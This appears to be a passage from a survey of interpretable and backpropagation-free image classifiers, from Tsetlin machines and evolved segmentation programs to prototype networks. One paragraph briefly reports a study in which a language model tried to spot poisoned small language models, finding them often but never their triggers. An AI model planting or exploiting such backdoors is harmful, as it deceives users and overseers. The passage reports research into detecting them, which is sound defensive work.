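On CIFAR-10, ASGE came within about one point of backpropagation, but on ImageNet it was only half as accurate with the same network. Its best ImageNet result in the first version of the paper was 26.21%. The second version reports 51.58%, but from an added ResNet-18 with four times the usual number of channels (feature maps), which Gong and colleagues trained for 90 passes through the data instead of 45. This network has roughly 16 times as many weights as a standard ResNet-18, because each filter also has four times as many inputs. Backpropagation's 46.16% came from a much smaller network, so the higher figure does not show that ASGE overtook it. Gong and colleagues also cite 69.22% for a ResNet-18 trained with a method that avoids backpropagation but derives each layer's target from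 the layer above.

### A class for every neuron

In *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026), published in November, every neuron in every trained layer belongs to one class. On CIFAR-10, each of the three layers has 1,280 filters, 128 for each class. Each filter still receives the outputs of every class's filters in the previous layer.

Each layer first applies competition within each class's group, keeping only the responses with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero. If a group of four has responses of −3, 0.2, 2 and −0.1 and two are kept, the result is −3, 0, 2 and 0. The group's score is the average of the squares of the kept responses, here (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. The network adds each class's scores across all layers and predicts the class with the highest total.

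The method learns by a version of Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when activity at both its ends is strong at the same time. Suppose the two highest scores are 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". If the image shows a cat, the relative gap of (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2 exceeds the required 0.05, so no weights change. If it shows a dog, each connection into a dog or cat neuron contributes the product of its input and output, with a positive sign for dog neurons and a negative sign for cat neurons. An input of 2 and an output of 3 would therefore give +6 or −6. The optimiser combines each product with a running average of earlier ones and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight into a neuron moves by the same amount. It also shrinks the weights of very active neurons to stop them growing without limit.

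Over four runs, this method averaged 98.14% on MNIST and 80.69% on CIFAR-10. A slightly different weight update gave 98.19% and 80.67%. The CIFAR-10 result is about ten points below ASGE's, and the network has 55.7 million weights, nearly five times as many as ResNet-18. But Loverich trained it without altered copies of the images or calculating any derivatives.

The class assignments make it look as though a reader could open the network and find cat detectors in the cat groups. Loverich did not test this, but did measure how well each layer classifies by itself:

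| Layers used for the score | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 56.93% | 11.19% |
| Second only | 91.61% | 32.56% |
| Third only | 98.08% | 72.01% |
| All three | 98.14% | 80.69% |

On CIFAR-10, the first layer's class scores are barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. The label "cat" on a first-layer filter is therefore almost no guide to what the filter detects, which may be an edge that is useful for many classes. The squaring makes the labels even harder to interpret, because a pattern that produces a strong negative response counts as much towards "cat" as its exact opposite, which produces a strong positive one.

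### Features from average gradients

Recursive feature machines don't use layers. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced them in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). A later version of the paper, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models*, appeared in *Science* in 2024.

The starting point is a kernel machine, an older kind of model that compares a new image with every training image. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities:

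f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ d(xᵢ, x)), where d(x, z)² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z)

The constant γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M determines how much each pixel, and each pair of pixels, counts towards the distance. At first, M is the identity matrix, so all pixels count equally. The method finds the weights αᵢ by solving a system of linear equations. It then replaces M with the average gradient outer product:

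M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists how much a small change to each pixel would change the prediction for training image i. The machine solves for the weights again with the new M and repeats the cycle several times.

Suppose images have two pixels and the gradients for two training images are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average product has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, a change of 1 in the first pixel counts as a distance of 3, while the same change in the second pixel counts as 1. Pixels that strongly affected the prediction therefore have more influence on the next round's prediction.

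The diagonal of M has one number per pixel value, so a person can view it as a picture. Each number is the squared saliency of that pixel value, averaged over the training images. Unlike a saliency map added after training, the diagonal is part of the calculation, because the machine uses M to measure similarity. Radhakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated this with 553 pictures of aeroplanes and trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The machine fitted every training image from the start but was 55.8% accurate on new ones. After several rounds, its accuracy on new images reached 100%, and the picture of M showed that it had learned to rely on the star.

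The average gradient outer product also helps to explain ordinary networks. If W holds the weights of a layer, then WᵀW describes which patterns in its input the layer amplifies. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that in fully connected networks this matrix is nearly proportional to the average gradient outer product. On four face-classification tasks, the correlation between the two in the first layer was at least 0.97. The *Science* version extends the evidence to convolutional networks and language models.

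The average also exposed a fault in a network that recognised lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. The map highlighted the eyes instead of the lips. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance.

This is good evidence about which pixels matter, but it does not explain individual units. Two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same WᵀW as two units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), although they detect different things. The picture also shows only the diagonal of M, which has about 764 million entries for a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, most of them describing pairs of pixel values. Each decision is still a sum with one term for every training image.

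A fixed map of pixels suits centred faces and stars that always appear in the same corner, but works less well for photographs in which a cat may be anywhere. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their machines learn only the kind of features found in a network's first layer, and their main benchmarks were tables of data, not photographs. On 121 such datasets, the machines averaged 85.37% accuracy and neural networks 79.37%. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists later uses that include monitoring and steering AI models, but not classifying images.

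### Whether local rules produce readable units

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct claim that local learning makes networks readable. Animal visual systems learn without a global error signal, and they contain highly selective neurons arranged from simple to abstract. Tang and colleagues therefore expected a local rule to produce "monosemantic" neurons, which each have a single meaning.

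Their method, GCFF, adds three small layers to frozen features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It divides the neurons into one group per broad category, about 300 for ImageNet and 10 for STL-10, a smaller photograph collection. During training, the image's category determines which group processes it, and the groups share no weights. A positive input is the sum of the CLIP features of two images from the same category, and a negative input is the sum for two images from different categories. Each layer learns by the forward-forward rule, with the average squared activity as its goodness.

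Each group is trained to respond less to negative inputs, which contain the features of an image from another category. This rewards telling categories apart, but does not specifically reward distinguishing within a category, such as between breeds of dog. Tang and colleagues, however, say that a group never encounters other categories and so has to discover distinctions within its own.

To measure whether each neuron had a single meaning, they found the 20 images that activated it most and kept the neurons whose images were most alike according to CLIP. An AI model wrote captions for the 20 images and a one-sentence explanation of what they had in common. Two AI models then judged whether the explanation applied to each caption. Across 430 selected neurons, the explanation applied in about 83% of cases, and the two models' judgments matched 91% of the time. In the examples shown, a first-layer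 neuron responded to eggnog, a second-layer neuron to things that fasten or link, such as padlocks and chains, and a third-layer neuron to water in the background.

These neurons do seem to have recognisable themes, but the test was lenient. Tang and colleagues chose neurons whose top images were alike, which made a high score likely and provides little evidence about the other neurons. The judges saw only images that activated the neuron, so a vague explanation such as "an object outdoors" could score well. In the language-model study by Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, the descriptions had to separate activating passages from random ones. Most importantly, Tang and colleagues scored no comparison model. The CLIP features came from backpropagation and already group similar images together, so the same layers might have scored just as well if they had been trained by backpropagation or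 even left with random weights.

Tang and colleagues also used GCFF to train networks from scratch. This would have been a better test of the biological argument, but they measured only accuracy:

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 87.9% | 65.86% |
| GCFF | 98.4% | 75.8% | 49.9% |

They call these the best results of any forward-forward method, but ASGE had already scored about 15 points higher on both CIFAR sets.

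*Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023), by Tosato, Basile and colleagues, reports that forward-forward training produced small groups of neurons that were active for particular classes, while standard training did not. However, networks trained on the goodness objective with backpropagation developed similarly sparse activity. This suggests that the objective, not the local rule, produced the effect. Cammarata's retrained Inception v1 also supports this conclusion, since its last-layer neurons became readable under ordinary backpropagation.

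Most local rules were developed for reasons other than explainability. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes forward-forward as motivated by the lack of convincing evidence that the brain sends error derivatives backwards. Gong and colleagues want to train networks on devices with little memory, and on CIFAR-100 their method stored 1.25 megabytes of activations at a time, compared with 150 megabytes for backpropagation. Both are good reasons to use a local rule, but neither requires a person to understand the trained network. To examine what the filters had learned, *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) used class activation maps, a post-hoc method also used on standard networks.

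## Learning rules and programs instead of weights

The systems described so far all learn numbers, whether backpropagation, a formula or a local rule sets them. Other systems are designed to learn rules or programs that a person can read, check line by line and edit. Some learn logical rules about pixels, some assemble programs that process an image, and others search for a program that could have drawn the image.

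### Rules made by counters

Ole-Christoffer Granmo of the University of Agder in Norway introduced the Tsetlin machine in 2018. It learns rules such as "if this pixel is black and that one is white, vote for the digit 1". Every input is a bit, and each bit gives two literals, one that is true when the bit is 1 and its negation, which is true when the bit is 0. A clause joins some of these literals with AND, so it fires only if they are all true.

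For each clause, every literal has its own Tsetlin automaton, a counter with a fixed number of states. With six states, for example, states 1 to 3 exclude the literal from the clause and states 4 to 6 include it. The basic machine learns only by moving these counters up or down.

*The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of feedback. Type I feedback goes to clauses that should fire on a training image. If the clause fires, the counters of all true literals rise by one, which makes the clause more specific. The counters of false literals fall by one with probability 1/s. If the clause does not fire, every counter falls with probability 1/s, which gradually removes conditions. The engineer chooses s, and a larger value gives more detailed clauses. Type II feedback goes to clauses that fire when they should not. It raises the counters of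 excluded literals that are false for this image, until one of them enters the clause and stops it from firing.

A patch of three by three black-and-white pixels has nine bits and therefore 18 literals. Suppose a clause for the digit 1 starts by requiring the top centre and centre pixels to be black. The first patch comes from a 1, and only its middle column is black. The second comes from a 4, and its right centre pixel is black as well. The table gives the counters for five of the literals. The others start at 1 and stay excluded.

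| Literal | Start | After Type I feedback on the 1 | After Type II feedback on the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top centre is black | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Centre is black | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Bottom centre is black | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Right centre is white | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Left centre is black | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first update adds the bottom pixel to the clause, which now describes a vertical line. The second adds the condition that the right centre pixel is white, so the clause no longer fires on the 4.

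Each class has its own clauses. Half of them vote for the class when they fire and half vote against it, and the predicted class is the one with the most net votes. During training, if the correct class has v net votes and the engineer has set a target of T, each of its clauses receives feedback with probability (T − v)/2T. If T = 4 and v = 2, the probability is one in four. Once an image gets 4 net votes, it produces no more feedback for these clauses, so they can adapt to images of the class that they do not yet recognise.

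This makes each step of the learning easy to explain, because every movement of a counter follows from a short rule. The final clause is harder to explain, because whether it received feedback on an image depended on random draws and on the votes of all the other clauses, much as one weight in a network depends on the rest. *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines for Basic Boolean Operators* (Zhang, Jiao and Granmo) proves that training arrives at the correct rule for AND and OR on two bits when the examples contain no errors. In *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026), a machine trained on 12-bit examples, 40% of them mislabelled, still printed the correct rule, "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1". Both inputs are far smaller than even an MNIST image, which has 784 bits.

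### Sliding the rules across an image

The convolutional version applies each clause to every patch of an image, like a filter, and the clause fires if any patch matches. Extra bits encode the patch's position, so a clause can also require its pattern to appear in a particular area, such as the upper left. When a clause that fired receives feedback, the machine picks one of the matching patches at random and updates the counters using only that patch.

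On MNIST, Granmo and colleagues used patches of 10 by 10 pixels, which gives 361 positions per image. They printed some clauses as grids of black, white and "either". Four of these, one for each corner, form the outline of a 0. But they chose the examples to illustrate this, so the examples are not a fair sample of what the machine learned.

The machine was 98.82% accurate with 250 clauses per class and 99.33% accurate with 8,000. Raising accuracy by half a percentage point therefore took 80,000 rules in total instead of 2,500. In 2026, Thambawita and colleagues reported 99.11% accuracy on MNIST and 90.06% on Fashion-MNIST with 2,000 clauses per class.

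### Too many rules to read

Colour photographs need many more clauses. These are the main results on CIFAR-10:

| System | Year | Clauses | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional machine | 2025 | 2,000 per class | 65% |
| One machine with Drop Clause | 2021 | 60,000 | 75.1% |
| Best single machine in a composite | 2024 | 64,000 | 75.4% |
| Composite of 22 machines | 2024 | 22 × 2,000 | 79.5% |
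| Composite of 22 machines | 2024 | 22 × 64,000 | 82.8% |

*Drop Clause* (2021) switched off random clauses during training and also reached 45.2% on CIFAR-100. In *TMComposites*, Granmo (2023) acknowledged that Tsetlin machines struggled on both CIFAR sets and proposed combining several machines. Each machine receives the image converted to bits in a different way, and the composite rescales their votes and adds them up. Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024) reached 82.8% on CIFAR-10 this way in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025), which is also the source of the 65% result, still lists this as the record for Tsetlin machines. The ten benchmarks of Thambawita and colleagues do not include CIFAR-10.

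The record is roughly level with the 82% that Krizhevsky reports for early convolutional networks. It took at least 1.4 million clauses. Grønningsæter and colleagues do not make clear whether the 64,000 are for each class, and if they are, the total is about 14 million. At ten seconds per clause, reading 1.4 million would take almost two years of full-time work.

Even reading every clause would not explain a prediction, because each clause is only a condition for casting a vote, and the decision depends on the balance of votes from thousands of clauses. In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) accept that single clauses cannot explain a prediction without their interactions, so they summarise the clauses as pictures.

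The method explains a single decision by drawing the conditions of every clause that fired in favour of the label, at the places where the clause matched, and adding the drawings together in proportion to the clauses' weights. It describes a whole class by combining all the clauses that favour that class. Because a convolutional clause may match in several places, the method counts where each clause fired during training and draws it most strongly where it fired most often.

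Shende and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, using seven of its 40 attributes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. All seven tasks shared 25,000 clauses, each with a separate weight for every attribute. The machine's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 86.56%, compared with 88.07% for a ResNet50. On MNIST, a machine with 2,500 shared clauses was 98.5% accurate. The gap with a standard network is smaller on CelebA than on CIFAR-10, but the researchers chose the seven attributes because they were balanced. They report that Tsetlin machines are very sensitive to uneven classes, which limits their use on the full dataset.

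The pictures consist of the model's own conditions, so they are more direct evidence than a heatmap from a separate method. But adding up clauses hides which conditions belong together. Suppose one machine has the clauses "A and B" and "C and D", and another has "A and C" and "B and D". Their class pictures are the same, but an image with only A and B gets a vote from the first machine and none from the second. The pictures for single decisions also leave out the clauses that voted against the label. Shende and colleagues argue that their pictures are more transparent than heatmaps, but they base this on examples, not tests with people.

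Another response is to use fewer clauses. *Building Concise Logical Patterns by Constraining Tsetlin Machine Clause Size* (2023) limited the number of literals per clause and found that a machine with fewer clauses needed longer ones to reach its best accuracy. Hnilov's *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (2025) reached 92.18% on Fashion-MNIST with only two clauses per class, but each clause can have up to 1,200 literals. These clauses no longer work as AND rules, because a fuzzy clause loses one vote for each literal that fails. At these settings it can lose up to 1,200 votes before it has none left, so its vote is the number of literals that match. If one clause votes for the class and the other against it, the class score is in effect a single weighted sum of the input bits. That is a simple model, but a list of 1,200 conditions is not a readable rule. Hnilov's most accurate version reached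 94.68% with clauses of up to 30 literals, but it needs 8,000 clauses per class.

### What the bits leave out

Critics also object that turning an image into bits loses information. How much is lost depends on the method. Adaptive thresholding compares each pixel with the average of its surroundings, so a plain white wall and a plain black wall give the same bits. A thermometer code records whether each pixel is above each of several fixed thresholds. With thresholds at 50, 100, 150 and 200, brightnesses of 120 and 140 both become 1, 1, 0, 0. Clauses on thermometer bits are easy to translate back into statements about pixel values, such as "red is above 100 but not above 150".

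In experiments by Grønningsæter and colleagues, the choice of bits seemed to matter a great deal. With 64,000 clauses and no mirrored training images, a machine given only edges was 60.6% accurate on CIFAR-10. One with adaptive thresholding reached 70.2%, and one with colour thermometers reached 75.4%. The machines also used patches of different sizes, which may account for some of the difference.

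The remaining gap to modern networks may exist mainly because every clause works directly on the input, so no clause can define a wheel for another to use in describing a car. Lost information is unlikely to be the main reason, since a person can still easily recognise most photographs with only eight thresholds per colour. In 2019, Granmo and colleagues named a two-layer machine as their next step. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (2025) presents a version whose layers can pass messages along the connections of a graph. It beat a convolutional machine on CIFAR-10, but its graphs did not connect the image patches to each other, so the result does not show whether deeper rules help.

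### Evolving a program from known operations

Kartezio builds programs that segment images, which here means outlining cells or tumours. It avoids rules about single pixels by using image operations that specialists already use. Cortacero, McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary design of explainable algorithms for biomedical image segmentation*, gave it a library of 42 functions, such as blurring, finding edges and filling holes.

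A Kartezio program has up to 30 steps, each encoded as whole numbers that specify its function, the function's settings and the earlier results it uses. Kartezio starts with random numbers. In each round it makes five randomly altered copies of the current program, runs them on images on which an expert has drawn outlines, and keeps the best program. After 20,000 rounds it has tried about 100,000 programs. The user chooses the final operation, such as one that separates touching cells.

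Cortacero and colleagues explain one program for outlining melanoma tumours in stained tissue:

1. Subtract each pixel's hue from its colour saturation, which excludes immune cells.
2. Blur the result and apply an edge filter to find the tumour's border.
3. Pick out small areas that are darker than their surroundings.
4. Remove everything outside a mask made from the image's brightness.
5. Fill the holes in the remaining shape and smooth its edges.

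Each step produces another image, so a pathologist could look at the images and see where a mistake arose. The only explanation for why the search arrived at these steps is that they scored well. Kartezio's model and decisions are therefore transparent, but its learning process is mostly opaque.

Kartezio also needs few training images. On a collection of neuron images, with 89 for training and 11 for testing, its best program scored 0.89, compared with 0.91 for Cellpose, a deep network for outlining cells. A cell counts as found if the overlap between its predicted and true outlines covers at least half of their combined area. The 0.89 is a favourable figure because it is the best of many runs (35 for each size of training set), as judged on the test images. The averages are more informative. With six training images, Kartezio matched the average precision of Mask R-CNN, and with three it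 matched StarDist, although both networks had trained on all 89. Going from 30 images to 80 made no visible difference, so the method seems to gain little from larger collections.

Kartezio also did better than Cellpose at finding cell nuclei in melanoma tissue, but the comparison was uneven because Kartezio had trained on 12 images of that tissue, while the Cellpose model was general-purpose.

The readable example may not be typical. Cortacero and colleagues warn that some programs may be much less intuitive, especially with more steps or a larger library. For the tumour outlines, they also combined 100 programs, which raised the overlap score to 0.90. Single programs averaged 0.85, and the best scored 0.89. As with Tsetlin machines, the more accurate version is harder to read, because a reader would have to follow all 100 programs.

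*Defining the boundaries* (2023), a review of methods for finding cells, agrees that Kartezio performs comparably to deep networks but calls interpretability "often unnecessary for segmentation tasks". Biologists can often judge an outline by looking at it, unlike a diagnosis. Kartezio's programs only outline cells, so to separate killer T cells from their targets, Cortacero and colleagues added a statistical method that grouped the outlined cells by size and by the brightness of three stains. It agreed with human labels for 92.2% of 153 cells. *Have I Solved This Before?* (2026) continues work on evolved segmentation by exploring how to retrieve similar earlier problems.

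### Programs that draw the image

A program can also describe how an image was made. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum took this approach to handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Their method, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a program for drawing it. The program specifies how many strokes to make, which pen movements form each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. Running it again with small random variations gives a new example of the same character.

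To recognise an image, the method searches for programs that could have drawn it and ranks them using Bayes' rule:

P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

For example, a person can draw a cross as two strokes that intersect or as four that meet in the middle. Suppose the two-stroke program has a probability of 0.02 and the four-stroke program 0.0001, and their probabilities of producing this exact image are 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.01 and 0.00006, so the two-stroke program is a much more probable explanation of the image. The method uses recordings of people writing in other alphabets to learn which strokes and relations are common.

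Lake and colleagues tested their method on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Each problem was to match an image to one of 20 new characters, given one example of each. The method was wrong 3.3% of the time, people 4.5% and a convolutional network 13.5%. In another test, judges tried to tell the method's drawings from people's and were right only about 52% of the time.

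The company Vicarious applied a related idea to distorted text with its recursive cortical network, which George, Lehrach and colleagues described in *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency and breaks text-based CAPTCHAs* (2017). The network models how shapes produce an image and was not trained by backpropagation. It represents a letter as a hierarchy of contour parts. Some nodes require several parts together (AND), and others allow a part to appear in any of several nearby positions (OR). Further connections keep neighbouring pieces of contour aligned. The system first proposes letters from the image, then works back down the hierarchy to check which combination best explains the contours, including where letters overlap.

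The Recursive Cortical Network solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA images. Researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve it 1% of the time. A convolutional network solved 89.9% but needed about 50,000 times as much training data. The convolutional network was also more sensitive to letter spacing, and its accuracy fell to 7% when the letters were 25% further apart.

Both systems suit characters because designers can specify in advance what makes up a character. Photographs of cats have no comparable set of strokes, and fur and lighting matter as well as contours. Later work on Omniglot moved partway back to standard deep learning. In *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, Feinman and Lake (2020) kept the stroke-by-stroke program but used neural networks to choose the strokes. The model's error on the same matching test was 5.7%, higher than that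 of the 2015 method.

### Code written by language models

Bayesian program learning and Kartezio depend on people to supply the building blocks, but language models can write new ones. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had language models write features as short Python functions that each turn an image into one number. Decision trees then combine these numbers.

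Their more accurate method on images, D-ID3, grows a decision tree. It repeatedly finds the branch end with the most errors and prompts the language model with the tests that lead there and the classes that are mixed up. The model proposes new features, and the method adds the one that best separates the classes. At a point where the tree confused 8s and 5s, for instance, the model wrote a 30-line function that counts loose ends of ink, because closed loops have fewer than open strokes. After up to 1,000 such steps, Poesia and Sampaio used the features to train a random forest, a group of 500 decision trees that decide together.

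| System | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.71% | 89.54% |
| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.6% | 88.29% |
| D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini | 96.91% | 88.51% |
| D-ID3 with GPT-4o mini | 93.71% | 83.80% |

The features the language models wrote added only 1.3 points on MNIST and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST over the same kind of forest trained on raw pixels. Poesia and Sampaio call the best results comparable to those of neural networks, but those networks scored low. Granmo and colleagues list a smaller ResNet at 99.56% on MNIST and 92.00% on Fashion-MNIST. However, the language models never saw the training images and had to guess useful features from the class names. GPT-5 mini did much better than GPT-4o mini, so stronger models might improve the results further.

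The features are much easier to understand than filters. Poesia and Sampaio showed this on Waterbird, a dataset in which most land birds appear in front of land and most water birds in front of water. Their system correctly classified every land bird on a land background, but only 84% of those on a water background. For one mistake, the descriptions of two of the three most influential features mentioned vegetation, so anyone could see that the system was relying on the background.

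However, Poesia and Sampaio found those features with SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each feature contributed, because nobody can follow 500 trees by hand. In their experiments, the features often ran to tens of thousands of lines of code. A language model's description of a function gives only its intended purpose. A function labelled "bird color cue", for example, measures reddish pixels in the centre of the image, whether or not a bird is there. Poesia and Sampaio note that their features, like Tsetlin clauses, cannot build on one another, and they expect this to matter for harder images.

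In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) aim for something shorter, a list of rules. They repeatedly give a coding model a sample of labelled examples and ask it for the next rule. The resulting lists often outperformed the best earlier rule-learning methods on tabular data, especially with few examples, and outperformed them by large margins on text. The experiments did not include images. A similar method for photographs would first need meaningful inputs, such as the named attributes in a concept bottleneck.

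### Readable code that calls opaque networks

In visual programming, a language model turns a question about an image into a short program that calls existing vision networks for the individual steps. To answer "Are the post and the sign both red?", the program would use one network to locate the post, crop the image to that area, use a second network to identify its colour, do the same for the sign, and combine the answers with AND. A person can read the program and inspect each intermediate answer, but cannot see why the first network identified a particular object as a post.

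Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, found that the networks called by the program caused most of the errors. Training data for these tasks gives only the final answer, not the correct result of each step. Derivatives also cannot pass through the program, because each step keeps only the most likely result. Wan and colleagues therefore replaced these fixed choices with probabilities:

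P(answer) = Σₖ P(answer | box k) × P(box k)

Suppose the first network assigns a probability of 0.6 that the post is in one box and 0.4 that it is in another. The second network assigns a probability of 0.9 that the object in the first box is red and 0.2 that the object in the second is. The probability that the post is red is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the probability for the sign is 0.5, the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31. This number changes smoothly as either network changes, so backpropagation can train both networks from the final answer.

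| Task | BLIP, before and after | InternVL1.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GQA, questions about everyday scenes | 51.0, 54.7 | 56.3, 58.9 |
| NLVRv2, reasoning about pairs of images | 73.6, 81.2 | 78.2, 80.5 |
| Open Images, questions about photographs | 44.9, 64.9 | 40.6, 85.1 |

Replacing BLIP with InternVL1.5 as the network that answers questions about the image raised accuracy on Open Images by as much as 44.5 points, while the program stayed just as readable. Success therefore depends mostly on the network, whose workings nobody can read.

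This kind of training could even make the program misleading, because the final answer does not show whether the chosen box contains a post. If a box around a red car leads to the right answer more often, training can favour it, and the line meant to locate the post would then select the car instead. To rule this out, engineers would have to check the boxes against correct ones, which these datasets lack.

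It would help if the networks that a program calls could also be turned into code. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) reports a first step. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, wrote the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Two models then independently translated the weights into Python code that chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But Astra had written those weights directly, and they behave like a compiled program, so the translation recovered a structure that was already there. A network trained on photographs may not contain such a structure. When Astra was given the weights of small language models in the same study, it often identified the one that had been poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described the harmful behaviour.

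## Constraining a deep network to decide by examples or named concepts

Visual programs put readable code on top of unreadable networks, but other researchers build the readable part into the network itself. They keep the deep features that make standard networks accurate, and usually still train with backpropagation, but restrict how the network turns those features into a decision. Some make it decide by prototypes or through a concept bottleneck. Others change the basic unit so that the network's calculation for any one image reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels.

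### Comparing a bird with parts of other birds

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known prototype system, ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), which recognises bird species and car models. It starts with the convolutional layers of a network already trained on ImageNet. These turn a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 features at each position. A prototype is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, so the 200 species in CUB-200-2011 need 2,000.

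For every prototype, the network finds the grid position with the closest features. If d is the distance between the two lists, the similarity score is

log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match (d = 0) scores about 9.2, a distance of 0.1 scores 4.6, and a distance of 1 scores only 0.7. Each species' total is a weighted sum of these scores. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. With weights of 1, the two matches add 10.891 points to the total for that species.

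Training has three stages:

1. Backpropagation adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. As well as the classification error, it reduces the distance from each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and increases the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The final weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.
2. The system replaces each prototype with the features of the closest patch from a training image of the same class. Every prototype now corresponds to part of a real photograph.
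3. With everything else fixed, training adjusts the final weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that a likeness to one species rarely counts as evidence against another.

The second stage changes the network, which could alter its predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the top class's score is far enough ahead of the others. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must be at least 2 × 10 × log 2, or about 14 points, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

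The researchers compared ProtoPNet with the same networks without prototypes, using photographs cropped to the bird:

| Convolutional layers | ProtoPNet | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding prototypes raised the accuracy of the two VGG networks and lowered that of the others by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader would then have 6,000 prototypes to consider. Cropping the photographs also raised accuracy. On whole photographs, single ProtoPNets reached 72.7% to 75.7%, and three combined reached 80.8%.

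ProtoPNet changes how a network decides much more than how it learns. Backpropagation still produces the features, with two extra terms in the error, so nobody can say why a particular feature measures what it does. Only the third stage of training is easy to analyse, because it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The user can see which stored patches counted towards a decision and by how much, which is more than a saliency map offers. Rudin, a co-author of ProtoPNet, uses such networks to argue against black boxes.

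Even the displayed patches are approximate. The network compares features at one of 49 positions, but after many convolutional layers those features depend on a much wider area of the image. To draw the patch, Chen and colleagues enlarge the map of similarity scores to the size of the image and put a rectangle around the top 5% of values. According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a linear classifier; that depends on how the model's makers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real data and validate them.

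### Prototypes without retraining the features

*Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* (Angelov, Kangin and Zhang, 2023) describes IDEAL, a system that drops joint training. IDEAL takes frozen features from a vision transformer trained on a very large outside collection of images. It groups the new training images by k-means clustering and uses the centre of each group as a prototype. A new image gets the class of the nearest prototype. This is close to the old hybrid of LeNet-4 and nearest neighbours, but with far better features and fewer stored examples.

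The table compares frozen features with fine-tuned ones, which backpropagation has adjusted further on the new images:

| Features | Decision | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | random training images as prototypes | 93.23% | 72.39% |
| Frozen | k-means prototypes | 95.59% | 79.12% |
| Fine-tuned | random training images as prototypes | 98.56% | 89.90% |
| Fine-tuned | k-means prototypes | 98.53% | 90.48% |
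| Fine-tuned | the transformer's own last layer | 98.51% | 90.29% |

Without fine-tuning, IDEAL was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the standard transformer on CIFAR-10 and 11 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, but it needed only about a seventeenth of the training time on CIFAR-10. With fine-tuning, the accuracy gap disappeared, but choosing prototypes carefully no longer helped, because fine-tuned features separate the classes so well that almost any training image works as a prototype. If the system could swap a prototype for a random training image, that prototype explains little about why a new image belongs to its class.

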